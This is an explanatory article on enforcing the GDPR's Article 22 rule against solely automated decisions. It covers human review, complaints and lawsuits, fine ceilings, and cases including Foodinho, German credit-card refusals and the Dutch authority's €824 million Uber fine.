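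Independent bodies reverse decisions more often. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. Tech Policy Press' *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* reports that one of these bodies, the Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three quarters of the 1,500 decisions it ruled on. Some of those reversals happened only because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so not every reversal shows that the platform was wrong.

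A large share of contested decisions are reversed on review. These reversals do not necessarily show people correcting software, because people made some of the original decisions and software may have helped with the review. Removing a post also differs from refusing a loan, because a platform can often restore a post at no cost, while a lender that reverses a refusal risks its money.

No comparable EU-wide count exists for Article 22. The GDPR does not require banks, employers or benefit agencies to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how many decisions change as a result. Few such figures are public, so the article's main safeguard is largely unmeasured.

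Even a published reversal rate would not show how accurate reviewers are or how many wrong decisions remain. For example, a lender's software might refuse 1,000 people, 60 of them wrongly. If 50 people ask for a review, including 15 of the 60, and the analyst corrects all 15 mistakes and no others, the reversal rate is 30% even though she decided every case correctly. The other 45 wrong refusals still stand because those applicants never asked for a review.

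### When review has helped

Reviewers have done best when they had information that the software lacked, as the Dutch data protection authority (AP) assumes in its guidance. This was true of the child protection staff and of the loan officers who gathered qualitative information. When a review follows a complaint, the person who complained usually has to supply the missing information.

Showing reviewers why the software reached its result also helps, though the evidence is mixed. In Lu's experiment, the reasons helped staff find cases where the recommendation did not make sense. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. An explanation is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it against the file, as she could with "two missed payments",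 and least useful when it only sounds plausible.

Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision. This supports the AP's advice to have reviewers decide some cases before seeing the software's output.

Some designers would have the software warn the reviewer when a prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues prefer this, for legal reasons, to hiding uncertain predictions from the reviewer, but they consider it an open question whether the warnings improve decisions. Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with little lending history, so their applications would be flagged more often and might take longer.

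Finally, reviewers need time and a reason to use it. The loan officers Chen and colleagues studied contributed less when they were tired, and their soft information was more useful when the company judged them on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. Even that measure doesn't capture the mistake Marta is complaining about, because a lender finds out when an approved borrower defaults but rarely learns that someone it refused would have repaid.

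## How the rule is enforced

Suppose Marta asks her bank for a human review and the bank never answers. She can complain to a supervisory authority, sue the bank, or do both at once. A complaint is free, and the authority investigates it. A lawsuit costs more, but only a court can award her compensation under the GDPR.

### Complaining to an authority

Marta can complain to the data protection authority in the EU country where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. She does not have to prove that software refused her, because the authority can demand the bank's records, question its staff and inspect its offices. She can also ask a non-profit organisation to complain for her, as noyb did for the Austrian energy customer. The authority must update her on the complaint within three months, but the GDPR sets no deadline for resolving it.

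An authority that finds a breach can reprimand the bank, order it to take specific steps, restrict or ban its use of the data, and fine it. The money from a fine goes to the state, so Marta would gain more from an order to review her application. Orders can also change how a company works. PPC Land (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting them.

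In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on when authorities should impose fines. An authority should ask whether the law allows a fine for the breach, whether the company is responsible for it, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, how serious the breach was, and whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A minor breach should generally lead to a reprimand at most. For anything more serious, there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine. The Board took comments until 13 November, so the details may still change.

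If the authority rejects Marta's complaint, she can take the authority to court, as OQ did in Hesse. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision making rulings* explains that the Court of Justice requires courts to review such decisions in full. Judges must do more than check that the authority received the complaint, investigated it and replied. But winning does not guarantee a penalty for the company. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that an authority need not act on a proven breach if no measure is needed, for instance because the company has already corrected it.

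### When the company has its headquarters elsewhere

Companies that automate decisions often operate in many countries. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads the case. If Marta lived in Lyon and the bank had its head office in Amsterdam, she would complain to the CNIL, the French authority, which would pass the case to the Dutch AP. The AP would investigate and send a draft decision to the CNIL and any other authority concerned. Those authorities would have four weeks to object. If the authorities could not settle an objection, the EDPB would vote on it, and the AP would have to follow the result.

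This spares the company from answering a separate investigation in every country, and Marta can deal with an authority in her own language. But everyone depends on the lead authority. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the other authorities repeatedly thought the Irish regulator too lenient. According to *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), they had by then overruled 75% of its investigation decisions in EU-level cases through votes at the EDPB. They had overruled only one other country's regulator, in a single case.

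### Suing the company

A person whose application a bank has refused by automated decision can sue the bank in the country where they live or where the bank has an establishment. The court can order the bank to review the application or explain the refusal. Suing can be quicker than complaining to a data protection authority. Some of the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam won on appeal in April 2023, more than three years before the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the company over similar decisions.

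Compensation is harder to get. The Court of Justice held in May 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The breach must have caused the person damage. The damage can be distress as well as financial loss, and it does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

Suppose Marta wanted to repay the €4,000 over three years at 7% interest and, after the bank refused, borrowed it elsewhere at 12%. She pays about €340 more in interest. To recover that from the bank, she has to show that an analyst who reviewed her application would have granted the loan. If the analyst would have refused it too, she would have paid the higher rate anyway, and the bank's silence caused her no harm except perhaps some distress. Few people would hire a lawyer for €340, so such claims make more sense when many people bring them together.

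### The ceiling on fines

The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 or the duties to inform people is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 4% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For some other breaches, such as failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the limits are €10 million and 2%.

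The relevant turnover is usually that of the whole corporate group, so a company cannot lower the ceiling by running its software through a small subsidiary. For a lender with an annual turnover of €30 million, the ceiling is €20 million, two thirds of its turnover, so a fine close to the ceiling would be hard to call proportionate. Authorities set the actual amount based on factors such as the seriousness and length of the breach, the number of people affected, the harm they suffered and how far the company cooperated.

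### Few cases in the early years

*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reviews how courts and authorities dealt with automated decisions up to the spring of 2022. It draws on more than 70 cases from 18 countries in the European Economic Area, as well as from the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Only 19 were court rulings. The others included enforcement decisions, opinions and general guidance, and some of the material was older than the GDPR.

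FPF's *ADM Case Law* (2022), a set of slides, counts 70 cases in 20 jurisdictions, including guidance. That is less than one per jurisdiction per year over the four years the GDPR had applied. The slides describe the number of decisions since 2018 as high, which may be true for an article that courts had hardly touched under the old Directive. FPF did not try to list every case, so the true number was higher, but it was probably still small compared with the number of loans, jobs and benefits that software refused in those years.

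Authorities also acted against automated systems without using Article 22. In early 2022 the Hungarian authority fined a bank more than €650,000 for using software that analysed the emotions of customers who phoned it, and gave the bank 60 days to comply with the law. The authority did not assess the software under Article 22, because the results only helped employees decide what to do next. FPF found that courts and authorities had often protected people through the GDPR's rules on transparency, fairness and consent when a decision did not meet Article 22's threshold.

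Enforcement of the GDPR as a whole was fairly light in cross-border cases. By late 2022, authorities had taken 159 measures in cases on the EDPB's register of final decisions. *5 years GDPR crisis* classes 64% of them, about 102, as reprimands, and counts 28 fines in four and a half years. The law firm CMS, which tracks fines across Europe, lists breaches of rules other than Article 22 as the most common reasons for fines: having no legal ground for using data, disregarding the GDPR's general principles, and poor security.

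### Delivery riders and rejected credit cards

The best-known early fines under Article 22 came from Italy. In July 2021 the Italian authority, the Garante, announced a €2.6 million fine against the delivery company Foodinho. Foodinho's software scored riders partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and riders with high scores could book shifts before the others. A rider with a low score could therefore lose work without anyone at the company deciding it. The Garante found that Foodinho had not explained the system properly or checked that its results were accurate and fair, and that riders could not obtain human intervention. The fine also covered unrelated failings, such as keeping data for too long.

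A court in Milan annulled the fine because it considered the amount excessive. In September 2023 Italy's highest court overturned that ruling and sent the case back.

The Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million the same summer, for similar failings in a system that gave some of its roughly 8,000 riders earlier access to shifts. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho again, for €5 million. It had begun investigating after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence and the company's software sent him a message that it had deactivated his account. The Garante found that Foodinho, which had contested the earlier fine for much of the time since, was still allocating orders and blocking riders automatically without the safeguards in Article 22(3).

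Two German data protection authorities have fined financial companies for failing to explain why their software rejected credit card applications. In May 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank's software had rejected a customer with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms and would not tell him what had counted against him. The authority found that he could not contest the refusal without knowing the reasons. The bank cooperated and accepted the fine. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another company €492,000 for not giving adequate reasons to several customers with good credit whom its software had rejected. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

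In both German cases, the authorities fined the company for how it responded to customers' questions, not for letting software decide. A bad response is much easier to prove because the customer has the company's letter. An authority has no such document when it tries to show that nobody took part in a decision.

These three Italian and two German fines add up to about €10.9 million. The AP's fine against Uber was about 76 times as large.

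### The complaint of 171 French drivers

The Uber case began in France, where 171 drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The organisation filed a complaint with the CNIL on their behalf in 2020 and added to it in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers objected to how little Uber told them about its use of their data, to its transfers of data outside the EU and to the automated decisions that disconnected them from the platform.

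Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the CNIL passed the case to the AP. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The CNIL helped check and analyse the evidence and later examined the AP's draft decision.

The AP dealt with the subjects of the complaint one at a time. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, and in July 2024 it fined the company €290 million for sending their data to the United States without proper protection. In the last decision, on automated deactivation, it fined Uber €824,990,000. The AP signed that decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later.

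The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings of the Dutch data protection authority (AP) for 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP concluded that Uber had breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. Uber had stopped both breaches by the time of the fine.

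According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said in the authority's statement that these decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

According to the CNIL, the AP found that no humans were involved in the process. That made the legal question simpler than in the Amsterdam lawsuits, where the judges had to decide how much human involvement is enough.

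### How large the fine was for Uber

PPC Land puts Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine, 4% of turnover, was about €1.78 billion. The actual fine was about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. Uber takes in roughly €122 million a day, so its revenue would match the fine in just under a week, though its profit would take much longer.

The maximum fine is based on the company's turnover in the year before the fine, not during the breach. This made a large difference for Uber, whose revenue in 2018 was only about $11 billion. Had the AP used that figure, the maximum would have been about $450 million. A long investigation usually favours the company, which keeps its money in the meantime, but it also raises the maximum fine if the company grows quickly.

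Only one GDPR fine has been larger than Uber's, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States. The Uber fine equals 72% of the total that all authorities in the European Economic Area imposed in 2025, which was about €1.15 billion. The AP has not made public how much of the Uber fine was for the automated decisions and how much was for the missing information.

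### Uber's defence

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. In a statement to the Associated Press, quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said that the Dutch regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's current safeguards include human review and a chance for drivers to appeal. Stopping a breach can reduce a fine, but neither stopping it nor offering an appeal makes the earlier decisions lawful if no exception covered them.

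Uber also disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. The AP found that software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings, while Uber maintains that it never automated any permanent deactivation. If Uber can prove this in court, it will defeat the most serious part of the case, leaving only the temporary deactivations.

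Brief suspensions could still breach Article 22. A driver who earns €600 a week loses about €260 if Uber blocks him for three days, and he doesn't know on the first day that it will be only three. But if most suspensions lasted an hour, their effect would be hard to compare to that of a legal decision. The actual length of the suspensions described as "usually brief" may therefore matter a good deal on appeal.

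In its defence, Uber told Reuters that in 2021 it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low customer ratings. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations* puts the number of Uber drivers in Europe at about 120,000 at the time of the breaches behind that earlier fine, so 126 would be roughly one driver in 950. The later fine comes to more than €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers.

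However, the figure covers only one of the five years and one of the two reasons for deactivation. It leaves out everyone the software flagged for suspected fraud, a group that could be much larger, and the AP has not published its own count. Dividing the fine by the number of drivers is also misleading, because a fine is meant to deter the company, not to compensate the people it harmed. A company of Uber's size would hardly notice a fine that matched the drivers' losses. Still, authorities must consider how many people were affected. If the number turns out to be a few hundred, Uber would still deserve a fine but has a reasonable case for a smaller one.

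On 8 October 2026 the EDPB noted that no court had given a final ruling on the appeal. Uber is also still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024.

The drivers receive nothing from these fines. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers get data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation, its founder Paul-Olivier Dehaye told Reuters. The AP's findings would help such a claim if they are upheld on appeal, but the drivers would still need evidence of their losses.

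### Why enforcement takes so long

The AP fined Uber about six years after the drivers' complaint and about four years after the breaches ended. The delay was partly specific to Uber, because the AP decided the other two parts of the complaint first. But most complaints under Article 22 face some of the same obstacles, and many never reach an authority.

People complain only if they know that something is wrong. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, PPC Land reports. Probably fewer than the remaining three in five could use the right, because some of them will not know when software has made the decision. The French drivers were better placed than most, because a driver notices immediately when his account stops working, he can compare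 experiences with colleagues, and an organisation was willing to complain for all of them.

Once a complaint arrives, the authority has to establish that nobody took a meaningful part in the decision. No single document shows this, so investigators may have to examine the software's settings, when it blocked accounts, and the instructions and permissions given to staff. They may have to do this separately for each type of decision and each year in which the system changed. After an investigation of more than five years, Uber and the AP still disagree about whether humans approved the permanent deactivations.

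Cross-border cases take longer because authorities have to pass on the file, translate documents and agree on a draft. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will generally give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. The AP took 64 months from opening its investigation to fining Uber. The deadlines should help complainants, but the regulation gives authorities no extra staff. All the data protection authorities in the European Economic Area had a combined budget of about €327 million in 2022, according to *5 years GDPR crisis*, and Uber now takes in that much in less than three days.

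Regulators also have more work to do. In July 2026 the EDPB warned that complaints, partly driven by AI, were straining authorities, and it asked the Commission for a law that would let regulators in different fields share information. An authority with limited staff has to choose its cases. According to PPC Land, EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 show that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases. Its fine against Uber fits a pattern of rare but heavy fines. This may deter other large platforms, but it gives a small lender little reason to expect an investigation.

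Finally, companies appeal their fines, and an analysis from May 2026 found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced, or about €2.8 billion, was either annulled or still under challenge. This figure is a poor measure of how often authorities make mistakes, because it combines annulled fines with fines on which courts have yet to rule. Some large fines have failed, at least for now. A court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI, and a court in Luxembourg sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. The Berlin bank had little to gain from contesting its €300,000 fine, whereas a 10% reduction would save Uber €82 million, which could more than cover years of legal fees.

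### Recruitment software in 2027

Authorities can act without a complaint. Each year some of them examine the same subject in their own countries and compare the results, which the EDPB calls a coordinated enforcement action. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions by AI, as the subject for 2027. The authorities will examine tools that screen job candidates, focusing on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and on candidates' right of access to information about them.

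Recruitment is a good area for an authority to investigate without waiting for complaints, because complaints are a poor guide to problems there. A rejected candidate usually gets an email that reads the same whether a recruiter or a program rejected her, and she has little reason to investigate a company that does not want to hire her. The authority can ask an employer how many applications its software rejected last year and how many of those a recruiter opened. If the software rejected 15,000 people and recruiters opened 40 of their files, the authority does not need a complaint to act.

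The action's effect depends on which authorities join and what they do. Participation is voluntary, and authorities were to sign up in the weeks after the announcement. Participants can open formal investigations, which may lead to orders and fines, or just send employers a questionnaire. An employer that answers a questionnaire will describe its own recruiters' work, and may say that the recruiters make every final decision, as Austria's employment service said of its advisers.
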